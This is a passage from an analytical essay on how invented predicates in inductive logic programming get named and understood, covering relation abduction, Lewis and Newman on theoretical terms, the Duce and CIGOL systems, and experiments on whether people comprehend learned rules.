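r3(X,Z) ⇔ ∃Y ( r1(X,Y) ∧ r2(Y,Z) ).

In the film example, r1 links films to genres, r3 links films to languages, and r2 has to link genres to languages.

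If the *n* objects in the database are numbered, each relation can be written as an *n* × *n* matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if the relation holds between objects *i* and *j*, and 0 otherwise. Each entry of the product R1R2 then counts the intermediate objects that connect *i* to *j*. The function min1 replaces every count above 1 with 1, since one connection is enough. The problem becomes solving R3 = min1(R1R2) for R2.

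An exact solution would have to settle *n*² yes-or-no questions. With 10,000 objects that makes 100 million, which Sato and colleagues considered infeasible. Instead they let the unknown matrix X contain any real numbers and minimise

J = ‖R3 − R1X‖² + λ‖X‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ is a positive number. The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises large entries. The minimum is at

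X = (λI + R1ᵀR1)⁻¹R1ᵀR3,

where I is the identity matrix and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Finally, they turn X back into a relation by setting entries above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. They try 50 thresholds and keep the one whose result best reproduces R3.

They measure the fit between two sets of pairs with the F-measure, which is twice the number of pairs the sets share, divided by the sum of their sizes. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no pairs.

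The formula always gives exactly one X, but the data may permit many relations. The penalty on large entries makes the choice between them.

### Different relations with the same fit

Sato and colleagues tested the method on random relations among 10,000 objects. They generated r1 and r2, computed r3 from them, then hid r2 and tried to recover it.

| Chance that a given pair is linked | Pairs in the true r2 | Pairs in the abduced r2 | Wrong entries in r3 | F-measure for r3 |
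|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,216 | 998,936 | 3,434,829 | 0.947 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,190 | 99,923 | 3 | 1.000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,818 | 7,501 | 342 | 0.966 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,041 | 107 | 0 | 1.000 |

In the sparsest test, the abduced relation reproduces r3 without error, although it has 107 pairs and the true relation, r2, has 1,041. Sato and colleagues consider the smaller size an advantage because the relation summarises r3 more compactly. But someone trying to find out what r2 was is missing at least 934 of its pairs.

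In that test r1 had 1,035 pairs, so at most 1,035 of the 10,000 objects could serve as the intermediate Y. For the other 8,965 or more, the values of r2 don't affect r3, which leaves nearly 90 million entries of R2 free. The penalty sets them all to 0, but any other values would fit exactly as well.

The abduced relation can also be far too large. In another experiment, Sato and colleagues computed which objects each object in a network can reach by following links, then tried to abduce the links from the result. This is equivalent to recovering parent from ancestor. On very sparse random networks, they recovered the original links exactly in every run. On a citation network with 49,743 links, the abduced relation had 1,439,337. Following the abduced links leads from each paper to exactly the same papers as following the original ones, but a reader who took the abduced relation to mean "cites"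 would be wrong about more than a million pairs.

The same problem can arise even when every genre occurs in some film. Suppose relation A links adventure to English and musical to Hindi, while relation B links fantasy to English and romance to Hindi.

| Film | Genres | Actual language | Language according to A | Language according to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adventure, fantasy | English | English | English |
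| 2 | adventure, fantasy | English | English | English |
| 3 | musical, romance | Hindi | Hindi | Hindi |
| 4 | musical, romance | Hindi | Hindi | Hindi |
| 5 (new) | fantasy, musical | unknown | Hindi | English |

A and B have no pairs in common, and both fit all four known films, but they give different languages for the fifth. With λ = 1, Sato and colleagues' formula gives a weight of 0.4 to each of the four pairs in A and B and 0 to every other pair. Any threshold between these values keeps all four pairs, so the method returns a third relation, according to which film 5 is in both languages. The name genre_lang suits all three relations equally well, so using it for the abduced relation wouldn't help anyone predict the language of film 5.

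### Looking up the nearest named relation

For real data, Sato and colleagues used FB15k, an extract from the Freebase database which contains 14,951 entities and 1,345 named relations. They themselves chose the label genre_lang for a relation the database didn't contain. One of its likely pairs is (adventure, english), which would help explain why *The Lord of the Rings* is in English.

The rule that uses genre_lang predicts films' languages with an F-measure of 0.655, and Sato and colleagues compare this with 0 for a rule that uses genre alone. This comparison overstates how much genre_lang helps, because the genre-only rule, language(X,Y) :- genre(X,Y), predicts that an adventure film is in the language "adventure" and so was bound to score 0. A better baseline would be to guess the most common language for every film, but they don't report that result.

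They also automated a kind of interpretation. Whenever an abduced relation reached an F-measure of at least 0.5, the program compared it with all 1,345 named relations and picked the most similar one. The similarity score is the number of pairs two relations share, divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. Given where people live and what nationality they have, this search produced

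```
nationality(X,Z) :- live_in(X,Y), located_in(Y,Z).
```

So a person has the nationality of the country that contains the place where they live. This rule is readable, and the program recognised the abduced relation without anyone having to examine it and think of a name.

The match is only approximate, though. The rule with located_in has an F-measure of 0.415, far better than 0.007 for live_in alone. But the abduced relation must have scored at least 0.5, or the program would not have searched for a match. Replacing it with located_in therefore made the rule easier to read and less accurate. The search also returns the highest-scoring of the 1,345 relations however poor the match is. It relies on names that people supplied earlier, including some that Sato and colleagues simplified for their readers. It can't name a relation that is missing from the database, so a person had to name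 genre_lang.

At the end of the paper, Sato and colleagues write that they need a way to abduce many alternative relations instead of just one. A reader could then see where the alternatives disagree, as A and B do about film 5.

### Ramsey sentences and Lewis's definitions

Philosophers of science face a similar problem when a theory introduces a new word and the theory itself is the only clue to what the word means. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, calls the new words T-terms. All the words people understood beforehand are O-terms, whether or not they describe anything observable. If T[t₁, ..., tₙ] is the theory, with its T-terms displayed, then its Ramsey sentence is

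∃x₁ ... ∃xₙ T[x₁, ..., xₙ].

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, also by Lewis, illustrates this with a detective who tells the story of a crime involving three people called only X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, they are a realization of it. A listener can understand the story before learning who the three are.

SOLAR's hypothesis about the cello already has this form, and its O-terms include arm_close and connected. As with inv, giving X a new label, such as e1, would add nothing to what the hypothesis implies about bows and wrists.

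Unlike a fresh label, "increase upper arm impedance" uses terms people already understood, so substituting it for X adds a claim about the body that could be false. When Cropper and Dumančić renamed inv "parent", they could check the name against two clauses, but for the cellist's X they would have had only its three links.

Lewis's method for defining T-terms depends on how many realizations the theory has. If there is exactly one, each T-term names the corresponding part of it. If there is none, the terms name nothing, as with "phlogiston". The difficult case is when there are several. Rudolf Carnap's approach would let the terms name the parts of some realization without settling which. Lewis thought that any choice would be arbitrary, and preferred to say that the theory is false and its terms name nothing.

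On his account, X means "the thing that is directly caused by closing the arm and directly causes a steady bow and a flexible wrist". This defines X completely in words a cellist already knows, and no one has to think of a name. But the definition works only if exactly one thing fits it. If tension in the shoulder and stiffness in the upper arm both fit, X would name neither.

By the same standard, genre_lang in the film example names nothing, because A, B and the relation with all four pairs all fit. More data would narrow the choice. If film 5 turns out to be in Hindi only, then fantasy can't be linked to English, so adventure must be, and musical must be linked to Hindi. That rules out B and the four-pair relation, but leaves open whether romance is also linked to Hindi. Lewis accepted that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none, and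 he thought scientists could reasonably hope for exactly one. The random-graph tests give no reason for that hope when a relation is abduced from sparse data by a single equation.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general difficulty in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had argued that, apart from our own perceptions, we know only the structure of the world. Newman replied that this would mean knowing almost nothing.

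Two systems have the same structure if their members can be matched one to one so that related members correspond to related members. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a sheet of paper with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, then *some* relation gives the world a certain structure whenever there are enough things in it. Five teaspoons can have the structure of a family tree if we match them with Henry, Jane, John, Alice and Rose and pair the spoons whose counterparts are parent and child. So if we know only that some relation gives the spoons this structure, we know nothing about them except how many there are.

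Excluding relations that are only lists of pairs is an obvious defence and seems well suited to abduced relations, but Newman shows that it excludes very little. He calls such relations fictitious, in contrast to real relations, which have some property beyond holding between the things they hold between. Suppose a fictitious relation holds between an object called a and each of three others called α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links a to the same three objects, and it isn't just a list. So a defender has to ask for an *important* relation instead of a trivial one. Newman answers that if we know only which things two relations link, we have no basis for calling one more important.

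A Ramsey sentence implies that the theory gets the facts in the old vocabulary right, as well as how many things there are. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) calls it a confusion to think Newman showed that it states only the number of things. A theory can get the facts in the old vocabulary wrong. If films 1 and 2 had the same genres but different languages, for example, no relation between genres and languages would fit them both. So we learn something about films from the existence of a good r2. Newman's point applies to the remaining question of which fitting relation r2 is.

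Newman's own remedy was to admit that we know at least one relation directly, which he called causal proximity, and to describe the structure of the world in terms of it. Meta-level abduction similarly fixes the meaning of one relation. In the cello hypothesis, *connected* means direct causation, and only X is unknown. Nobody can satisfy the hypothesis just by making up a convenient set of pairs, because X has to be something that closing the arm really causes. Inoue's later, more general version of the method leaves the meaning of the links open, so its users have to supply it.

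Lewis gives a related answer to John Winnie, who had proved that no scientific theory has a unique realization. Winnie's proof allows an old term such as "bigger than" to change its meaning when applied to the theory's new entities. Lewis sees no reason to allow that, and without it the proof fails for any theory that applies old terms to new entities. Lewis's answer helps with the cellist's X, but not with genre_lang, because A and B both fit even when "genre" and "language" keep their ordinary meanings.

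Other philosophers have proposed counting only natural properties and relations, those that mark real similarities between things. Melia and Saatsi reject that restriction and prefer to strengthen the theory with phrases such as "it is physically necessary that", though their solution may need a notion of natural properties after all. Requiring necessity separates the two abduced examples. No law of nature prevents someone from making an adventure film in Finnish, so whatever genre_lang records is an accident of which films people have made and catalogued. The upper arm example might meet this requirement. Cellists could test it by stiffening the upper arm while holding it away from the body and seeing whether the bow still steadies and the wrist stays loose.

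## Cases in which people supplied the names

The cellist's X had no definition, so nobody could check the name "upper arm impedance" against one. Names in other published examples are easier to check, because the system supplies clauses and a person says what they describe. Two systems from the 1980s asked the user for names during learning. Later systems learn without asking, and their authors or readers add the names afterwards.

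### Questions to the user in Duce and CIGOL

Muggleton (1987), in *Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction*, describes a system that compresses rules by grouping some of their conditions under a new term. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, illustrate this with two rules for recognising a city:

```
city :- pop_1m, palace, parks, cathedral.
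city :- castle, pop_1m, parks.
```

Both rules require parks and a population of a million. Duce keeps those conditions in a single rule and puts a new term, z, where the rules differ:

```
city :- pop_1m, parks, z.
z :- palace, cathedral.
z :- castle.
```

It then prompts the user to name z, and the user answers "sights". The prompt also tests whether z is a concept at all, so the user may reject z.

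Duce's main trial used a chess endgame in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. Duce restructured an expert system that decides which positions White wins, and the chess expert Ivan Bratko found the new concepts meaningful. In a later paper, which Michie and Hayes-Michie attach to their report, Muggleton compared Duce's solution with human ones. He took the gap in complexity as a sign that Duce could be short-sighted in choosing new terms.

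CIGOL, which Muggleton and Buntine introduced a year after Duce, extends the method to rules with variables. Michie and Hayes-Michie print part of a session in which it learns to spot illegal chess positions. White has a king and a rook, Black has only a king, and it is White's turn. A position is illegal if two pieces share a square, if the kings are on neighbouring squares, or if the black king is in check. CIGOL starts with none of these rules and receives only the locations of the pieces.

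The user first enters an illegal position, with the white king on c4, the white rook on h1 and the black king on d5. CIGOL cannot generalise from a single example, so it stores the position unchanged. The user then enters a second illegal position, in which both kings are one row further up, on c5 and d6.

CIGOL's first proposal is to ignore the row numbers. If the rook is on h1, the white king in column c and the black king in column d, the position would be illegal whatever rows the kings are in. CIGOL asks whether this is always true, and the user answers no. (With the kings on c1 and d8, for example, the position is legal.)

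CIGOL then proposes a new predicate instead:

```
illegal(wk(c,X), wr(h,1), bk(d,Y)) :- p39(X,Y).
p39(4,5).
p39(5,6).
```

This time CIGOL prompts the user only for a name for p39. The user can type a name or reject the predicate as useless. The user types "adjacent", and CIGOL replaces p39 with that word in all three clauses.

The "no" kept a false rule out of the program and gave CIGOL its first negative example from the user. Typing "adjacent" changed only how the program reads, as the proof about renaming implies. Rejecting p39 would have changed the program itself, because CIGOL would have left the predicate out.

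The name also makes the program look more capable than it is. Since p39 is true of only two pairs of numbers, the new rule covers exactly the two positions the user typed in. A chessboard has 14 ordered pairs of neighbouring rows, and kings in columns c and d also touch when they are in the same row, which adds another 8 pairs.

Michie and Hayes-Michie describe p39 as a partial definition and remark that in another domain its name might have been "successor". Both names fit (4,5) and (5,6), but only "adjacent" fits (5,4). If CIGOL later asked whether the relation holds for (5,4), a user who had typed "adjacent" would say yes, and one who had typed "successor" would say no. So a name can affect what an interactive system learns, but only through the user's later answers.

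### Names added after learning

Metagol names the predicates it invents without user input. Muggleton and colleagues explain one of them, p1, as "parent" in a figure that also shows the target theory, the program they wanted Metagol to recover. That theory defines parent with the same two clauses as p1, so they could compare p1 with a known answer.

The gloss is correct, and it doesn't depend on which missing fact Metagol assumed. To explain why Jake is an ancestor of Bob, Metagol had to assume a missing fact, and it assumed that Ted is Bob's father. Given the facts and examples in the figure, it could equally have assumed that Ted is Bob's mother, and p1 would still hold between Ted and Bob.

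The predicate r_1_1 is harder to name. It comes from rules about which professor advises which student. Gentili and colleagues reproduce them from earlier work on PHIL, a system that takes a set of clauses as given and learns a probability for each:

```
advised_by(S,P) : 0.3 :- student(S), professor(P),
                         project(C,S), project(C,P), r_1_1(S,P,C).
r_1_1(S,P,C) : 0.2 :- publication(T,S,C), publication(T,P,C).
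```

The number after each head is the probability that the clause makes the head true when its body is true. So if a student and a professor have written a paper together as part of project C, r_1_1 holds for them with probability 0.2. Gentili and colleagues suggest renaming r_1_1 "collaborated on". In their paraphrase of the rules, a professor advises a student if both have worked on some project and collaborated on it.

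This paraphrase leaves out both probabilities. Under the usual semantics for such programs, each joint paper is an independent chance for r_1_1 to hold. The calculation for one shared project is as follows.

| Joint papers on the project | Probability of r_1_1 | Probability of advised_by from this rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

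The rule gives one joint paper a 6% chance of indicating an adviser, whereas a reader of the paraphrase would expect it to be conclusive. The name "collaborated on" doesn't fit r_1_1 very well either. Two people who have written a paper together on a project have collaborated on it, so a predicate with that meaning should have a probability of 1 here. r_1_1 is also never true of people who collaborate without publishing anything.

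The data may not determine the figure of 0.2. If no student and professor had more than one joint paper on any project, only the product of the two probabilities, 0.06, would affect the predictions. Raising 0.2 to 1 and lowering 0.3 to 0.06 would then not change the predictions, and r_1_1 would mean "published together on". The two versions make different predictions only for pairs with more than one joint paper on the same project.

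### Fixing the names in advance

A system that works without a user still needs symbols for the predicates it invents, and it can take them from a pool fixed before the search. Muggleton and colleagues' system, Metagol, adds a finite number of new symbols each time it moves on to larger programs. They prove that the learning problem is decidable if the rules have no function symbols and there are finitely many predicates and constants.

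Athakravi and colleagues declare placeholders in advance, along with the number of arguments each one takes. They propose starting with one argument and adding more until the learner finds a solution. In a small test, they gave their learner four objects, a two-argument placeholder called new, and many permitted ways of using it in a rule. The learner returned 20 hypotheses. One makes q(X,Y) true if X bears the relation new to anything, and another makes it true if X bears that relation to itself. Both add the single fact new(a,a).

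A pool of labels limits how many predicates the system can invent, and the labels can't describe concepts that don't exist yet. Filling the pool with English words wouldn't help, because nothing in the search would match "parent" to the right predicate, and a wrong word is worse for a reader than inv1. English names help only if the system can compare them with the data, as Sato and colleagues' program did with its named relations.

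### What the person contributes

When CIGOL prompts the user to name the predicate p39, the user has to decide whether it is worth keeping, choose a word for it, and connect it to what they know about chess. A person is more necessary for some of these tasks than for others.

A program can do some of the judging. Another of Muggleton's papers in Michie and Hayes-Michie's report describes a confidence measure for CIGOL based on compression. If a hypothesis lets CIGOL encode the examples in *k* fewer bits, the probability that random data would compress that much is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the confidence is at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Saving ten bits gives a confidence of more than 0.999.

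Muggleton tried CIGOL on observations about a lamp and a board. When the board was a tiny distance from the lamp, its illumination was huge, and when the distance was large, the illumination was small. CIGOL first suggested, with a confidence of 0.999, that any distance can go with any illumination, and the user rejected this. It then suggested, with a confidence of 0.99999, that illumination varies inversely with distance, and the user accepted. The confidence measure ranked the better hypothesis higher, but the user needed to know about lamps to see that the first was false.

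Michie and Hayes-Michie also mention versions of Duce and CIGOL that accept every suggestion automatically. These usually produce programs with incorrect generalisations. They lack both the user's names and the user's judgement, and the errors come from the missing judgement.

Choosing a word is the least demanding of these jobs. Connecting the predicate to outside knowledge is the one that needs expertise. The user who typed "adjacent" knows that rows 6 and 7 are adjacent too, and that adjacency works in both directions, but typing the word adds neither fact to the program. The cello researchers also contributed mainly outside knowledge, about muscles and joints. The name genre_lang adds hardly anything to the two relations it combines.

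### McDermott's warning

The word "adjacent" can easily make readers think that CIGOL knows these things too. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about such names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), calling them "wishful mnemonics". The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains them as names for what a programmer would like the program to do, rather than what it does.

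*wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He thought this begged the question and misled the researcher most of all. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* recounts his similar test for a program that stores the statement that happiness is a state of mind. After STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073.

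Invented predicates start with labels like G1073, so they go through McDermott's test before anyone renames them. A defender of renaming can also reply that nothing defined STATE-OF-MIND, whereas an invented predicate is defined by clauses, and anyone can check the name against them.

Muggleton's session with the lamp shows that such a check can find mistakes. The user went on to add observations about a globe and about heat, and CIGOL combined them using two invented predicates, which the user named "opaque" and "radiation":

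```
situation(dist(light,X,Y),E) :- radiation(X,E,S), opaque(X), inverse(Y,S).
radiation(X,heat(X,S),S).
radiation(X,illum(X,S),S).
opaque(board).
opaque(globe).
```

Muggleton explains the three arguments of radiation as the transmitter, the type of radiation and the receiver, but this doesn't match the first observation. There, the board is a tiny distance from the lamp and its illumination is huge. X is the board, E is illum(board,huge) and S is huge, so the rule uses radiation(board, illum(board,huge), huge). The first argument is the receiver and the third is the strength of the effect. The lamp is the transmitter, and it isn't an argument of radiation.

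The definition of "opaque" gives a reader much less to check. It lists a board and a globe, which are both opaque, but doesn't mention whether light passes through them. The same two facts would also fit "solid" or "man-made", and a reader couldn't use them to tell whether a window pane counts as opaque.

Another experiment in Michie and Hayes-Michie's report shows how far labels can diverge when people have no clauses to compare them with. They sent 13 chess masters and endgame specialists a 71-move win with a queen against two bishops, taken from a complete computer analysis of that endgame, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, and one of them saw no special phases. Another divided the play into phases of 10, 33 and 28 moves. The third put the breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60, but wondered whether the phases that people invent in such play are "really there". If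 a program had defined the phases, the masters could at least have checked their descriptions against the same definition.

The reply to McDermott also depends on readers checking. Someone who sees only "collaborated on" in a paraphrase has no reason to look for the 0.2. Experiments are needed to find out how names affect readers in practice.

### Examples chosen by a system's authors

These cases show that a learner can produce predicates that people can name, but not how often it does so, because authors naturally illustrate a system with examples that make sense. Estimating the frequency would require a list of every predicate the system invented on tasks chosen beforehand, and judges who didn't know the expected answer.

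The family examples don't meet that standard, since Metagol's target theory included parent from the start. Bratko's verdict on Duce is better evidence, because he was judging concepts in a difficult endgame. But a user could reject suggestions that made no sense while Duce was building those concepts, so we can't infer from his verdict what proportion of Duce's suggestions were meaningful.

Spotting illegal chess positions is one of the few tasks on which a demonstration can be compared with a larger trial. In a paper that Michie and Hayes-Michie also attach, Michie and Michael Bain report five runs of CIGOL, each with 40 illegal and 60 legal positions. The best program classified 91.4% of 1,000 test positions correctly, compared with about 66% for always guessing "legal". It had general rules for kings on the same square and for a rook in the same row or column as the black king. But it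 contained no invented predicate, and it covered neighbouring kings only by listing five individual positions. In the demonstration, two well-chosen examples and a helpful user had been enough to produce "adjacent".

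## Experiments with human readers

Bratko was an expert on chess endgames, and the user who typed "adjacent" knew how kings move, so neither case shows how well someone without that knowledge can work with a predicate called p1. Two experiments with students in Germany examined this, using programs about family relations that were almost identical to Metagol's.

The experiments build on a standard that Donald Michie proposed in 1988. He distinguished three levels of machine learning:

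- A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data.
- A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the data.

An ILP system reaches the strong level by printing its rules, even if they contain placeholder names. The ultra-strong level depends on readers, which makes explanation an empirical question, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. Michie's standard doesn't require readers to name anything.

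### Measuring comprehension and recognition

Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017), in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, took their method from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. They call a predicate symbol public for a group of people if it belongs to the background knowledge of every member, and private otherwise. For most adults "mother" is public and p1 is private. They then define four quantities:

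- **Comprehensibility** is the mean accuracy with which people can use a program to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again.
- **Inspection time** is the mean time they spend studying the program before they use it.
- **Recognition** is the mean proportion of times that people give the correct public name to a predicate whose definition they see under a private name.
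- **Naming time** is the mean time they spend studying the program before they give a name.

Comprehensibility measures whether people can apply a predicate, which they may do well without recognising it.

They define an invented predicate more broadly than Cropper and Morel do, as any predicate that the learned program defines and the background knowledge doesn't. This includes the target relation, which matters for interpreting their results because most of the naming data concern it.

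### The first experiment

The students saw a family tree of 17 people, the facts about who was whose father or mother, and a program for one of four relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent or ancestor. The program always called the relation p. One version of great-grandparent gave p1 the same two clauses as inv, one for father and one for mother, and used it three times:

```
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,V), p1(V,W), p1(W,Y).
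```

The other version had no p1 and spelled out all eight combinations of father and mother.

Sixteen computer science students at Imperial College London, all strong in Prolog (the language these rules are written in), tried the material first. Thirteen of them answered every question correctly, and most named the relations correctly even when the programs contained no familiar words. About a third made notes on their papers. Some of these notes showed that the students, without being asked, had written names they made up next to p and p1 before answering the questions.

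The main experiment used cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken at least one course in Prolog. Of the 87 who started, three didn't finish, and the researchers excluded six more for answering "don't know" to over half the questions. The remaining 78 worked under conditions that varied in three ways:

- The facts and rules used either public names (father, mother, and the names of people) or private ones (q1, q2, and two-letter codes for the people).
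- The program either contained p1 or did not.
- The request to name the predicates came either before or after the questions.

The experiment used a 2 × 2 × 2 design. Each student had the same kind of names and the same position for the naming request throughout, but saw p1 in two of the four programs. Students answered seven questions about each relation. Five asked whether p held between two particular people, and two asked for everyone who stood in the relation to a given person.

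*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports this experiment again along with a second one. The table compares students who gave p the right name with those who gave it a wrong one. It also shows the size of each program, which the researchers define as the number of occurrences of predicate symbols, function symbols and variables.

| Relation | Size without p1 | Size with p1 | Students who named p correctly | Their mean score out of 7 | Students who named p incorrectly | Their mean score out of 7 |
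|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

The four to seven students per relation who gave no name did worse still. Recognition of p ranged from 36% for grandfather to 69% for great-grandparent. Students who saw p1 had to name it too, but neither paper reports how many came up with "parent".

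Wrong names were often close to the correct ones. For grandparent, students wrote "grandfather" or "grandson", and for ancestor they wrote "related". Some who saw only private names described the pattern instead of naming it, for example by saying that X and Y "are connected via an internode".

### Can people apply a predicate they have misnamed?

Participants who gave incorrect names averaged more than 5 out of 7 on three of the four relations, which at first sight suggests that people can often apply a predicate without recognising it.

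The questions don't quite support that conclusion. The papers print the set for grandparent, so we can work out how a student who took p to mean "grandfather" would have answered. That student would wrongly deny that Mary bears p to Jo and would list only Bill, and not Alice, as bearing p to Bob, but would get the other five answers right. Students who named p incorrectly averaged 5.04, so they may have been applying the rules correctly or consistently applying the wrong concept.

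The correct answers were also unbalanced. Four of the five true-or-false answers for grandparent were "true", and the fullest option was correct in both of the other questions, so someone who always chose "true" and the fullest option would have scored 6.

On ancestor, the incorrect namers averaged 3.08 points, no better than chance. Guessing at random, without ever ticking "don't know", would earn an average of half a point on each of the five true-or-false questions and a quarter of a point on each of the other two, for a total of 3. Ancestor is recursive, which makes it harder to work through, but every student also saw it last, and Schmid and colleagues note that tiredness or boredom could explain the low scores.

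The definition of comprehensibility requires people to answer questions about a program without seeing it again, but the students saw it again on the page with the first question. Their scores therefore don't measure how well they could remember the program.

### Did finding a name help?

Correct namers outscored incorrect namers on every relation, by between 1 and 2.7 points, and all four differences were statistically significant. Finding the name may have enabled them to understand the program, but there are two other possible explanations. A student who is good at Prolog will tend both to answer the questions correctly and to notice that p is "grandparent". Answering the questions could also have helped students find the name, since someone who has just worked out that Bill and Alice both bear p to Bob has a strong hint about what to call it. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge this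 last possibility in their discussion.

The position of the naming request is better evidence because the experimenters controlled it. If looking for a name helps people understand, students who had to think of one first should have scored higher. In general they did not. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a name to save students some of the work of running the program in their heads.

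The strong link in the table therefore comes from comparing different kinds of students, and the part of the design that could have shown a causal effect didn't show one. Names could still be useful, because students asked later may have thought of a name anyway, as some did in the pilot, and students asked first may have settled on a wrong one.

Students who took longer over a program tended to score lower (the correlation was −0.38). Those who named p correctly usually did so faster than those who got it wrong, except on ancestor, though the difference was significant only for grandfather without p1. The researchers suggest that if a user is slow to name a predicate, an ILP system could show some pairs that the predicate is true of.

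### Did public names and p1 help?

Schmid and colleagues conclude that public names made the programs easier to understand. Average scores were higher with public names on all four relations, but the difference was significant only for grandfather (p = 0.03). It was close to significant for great-grandparent (p = 0.069). The 2018 paper repeats the conclusion without these figures.

The result concerns the names of the *background* predicates. Students in the public condition read "father" and "mother" where others read q1 and q2, but p and p1 were placeholders in both conditions. No student saw a program with p1 already renamed "parent", so the experiment can't show whether renaming an invented predicate helps. A direct test would show half the readers p1 and the other half "parent", with everything else the same.

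The researchers expected p1 itself to help most with great-grandparent, where it cuts the program to a quarter of its length. It helped there only when the names were private and the naming request came last, and that result was marginal (p = 0.09). This was one of four combinations of the other two conditions for great-grandparent. If p1 had no effect, separate tests of all four would produce at least one p-value of 0.09 or lower about 31% of the time.

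However, the estimated benefit in that condition was large, at 1.59 points out of 7. The 78 students were spread over eight combinations, with only about ten in each, and an experiment this small could easily miss a real effect. It seems that nobody yet knows whether p1 helped. On ancestor, students with private names and no p1 had the highest average, which the researchers found astonishing.

The experiment also tested just one invented predicate, p1, which meant parent in all four programs, so a student who worked it out once could reuse the answer. The students already knew what a parent is. Schmid and colleagues say they hope to study predicates that are new to the reader.

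### The two grandfather programs are different

In both papers, the two programs for grandfather amount to these, where p1 has its usual clauses for father and mother:

```
% without p1
p(X,Y) :- father(X,W), father(W,Y).
p(X,Y) :- father(X,W), mother(W,Y).

% with p1
p(X,Y) :- p1(X,W), father(W,Y).
```

The first program defines grandfather. The second defines X as a parent of Y's *father*, so it includes paternal grandmothers and leaves out maternal grandfathers. The two programs compare as follows in the students' family tree.

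| Pairs (X, Y) | Without p1 | With p1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jake and Harry, Jake and Susan, Bill and Bob, Bill and Jane, John and Sam, John and Jo | true | true |
| Jake and Ted, Jake and Megan | true | false |
| Matilda and Harry, Matilda and Susan, Alice and Bob, Alice and Jane, Mary and Sam, Mary and Jo | false | true |

They disagree about eight pairs and agree that p holds for only six. The intended clause was presumably p(X,Y) :- father(X,W), p1(W,Y).

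If this is only a misprint in the papers, it doesn't affect the results. But if the students saw the programs as printed, a student who correctly read the second program as "father's parent" might have lost credit for naming it, while one who wrote "grandfather" might have received credit. 46 students misnamed grandfather and 23 misnamed grandparent, but grandfather also came first, when the task was new to them.

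The doubt also applies to the finding about public names, because that finding was significant only for the grandfather relation. Grandfather is also the only relation for which the 2017 paper reports that the effect of public names depended on whether the program contained p1. This dependence could reflect how people read invented predicates, or it could arise because the two groups read programs with different meanings.

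The researchers knew that p1 meant parent, but the mistake still appeared in two papers. Unfolding p1 would have revealed it, because one of the resulting clauses starts with mother(X,W).

### Rules about an unfamiliar subject

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion itself. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent problem as chemistry so that the students could not tell they were looking at a family tree. The people became substances with codes such as ab and ac, father and mother became q1 and q2, and grandparent became "exothermic", a relation between two substances. In real chemistry, an exothermic reaction gives off heat.

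Forty-three students took part. One group of 22 first studied examples of pairs that were and were not exothermic, and tried to work out the rule. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and only one was correct. The group then answered seven questions like those in the first experiment, saw the rules that Metagol had learned, and answered another seven. The student who had worked out the rule also got full marks on both sets of questions, and the researchers excluded that student from the comparison of scores. A second group of 21 spent the first part on an unrelated task, then saw the rules and answered the questions once.

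| Group | Mean score before seeing the rules | Mean score after seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Went straight to the rules (21 students) | no test | 4.33 |

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 was significant (p < 0.001). Practice could explain some of the rise, since these students took two tests, but the second group scored 4.33 on its only test. The difference between 4.33 and 5.24 was not significant.

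The score of 1.76 is lower than the 3 that guessing would give on questions like the printed ones, so many of these students must have ticked "don't know" or followed a wrong rule. Part of the improvement may therefore come from students becoming willing to answer. The gain is still large, and it supports the researchers' claim to be the first to demonstrate ultra-strong learning.

The 2018 paper is the most widely cited evidence that people can learn from ILP rules, but it provides no direct evidence that people can understand predicates that the system invents. The paper shows the rules only in a picture, though its text refers to four of them. Muggleton's lecture slides, *Comprehensibility* (2024), print all four. They are the four clauses for grandparent with q1 and q2 in place of father and mother, so this is the unfolded version, which has no equivalent of p1. A program with p1 would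 have needed only three clauses.

The students knew nothing about q1 and q2 except which pairs of codes they linked, and the word "exothermic" gave them no useful information about the rule. Yet they could apply the relation to new pairs. Unlike someone who misread grandparent as "grandfather", they had no familiar concept to fall back on, so their success is better evidence than the first experiment that people can apply a relation without recognising it.

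### When explanations make people worse

Four short clauses are easy to understand. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tried longer rules and found that an explanation can do harm.

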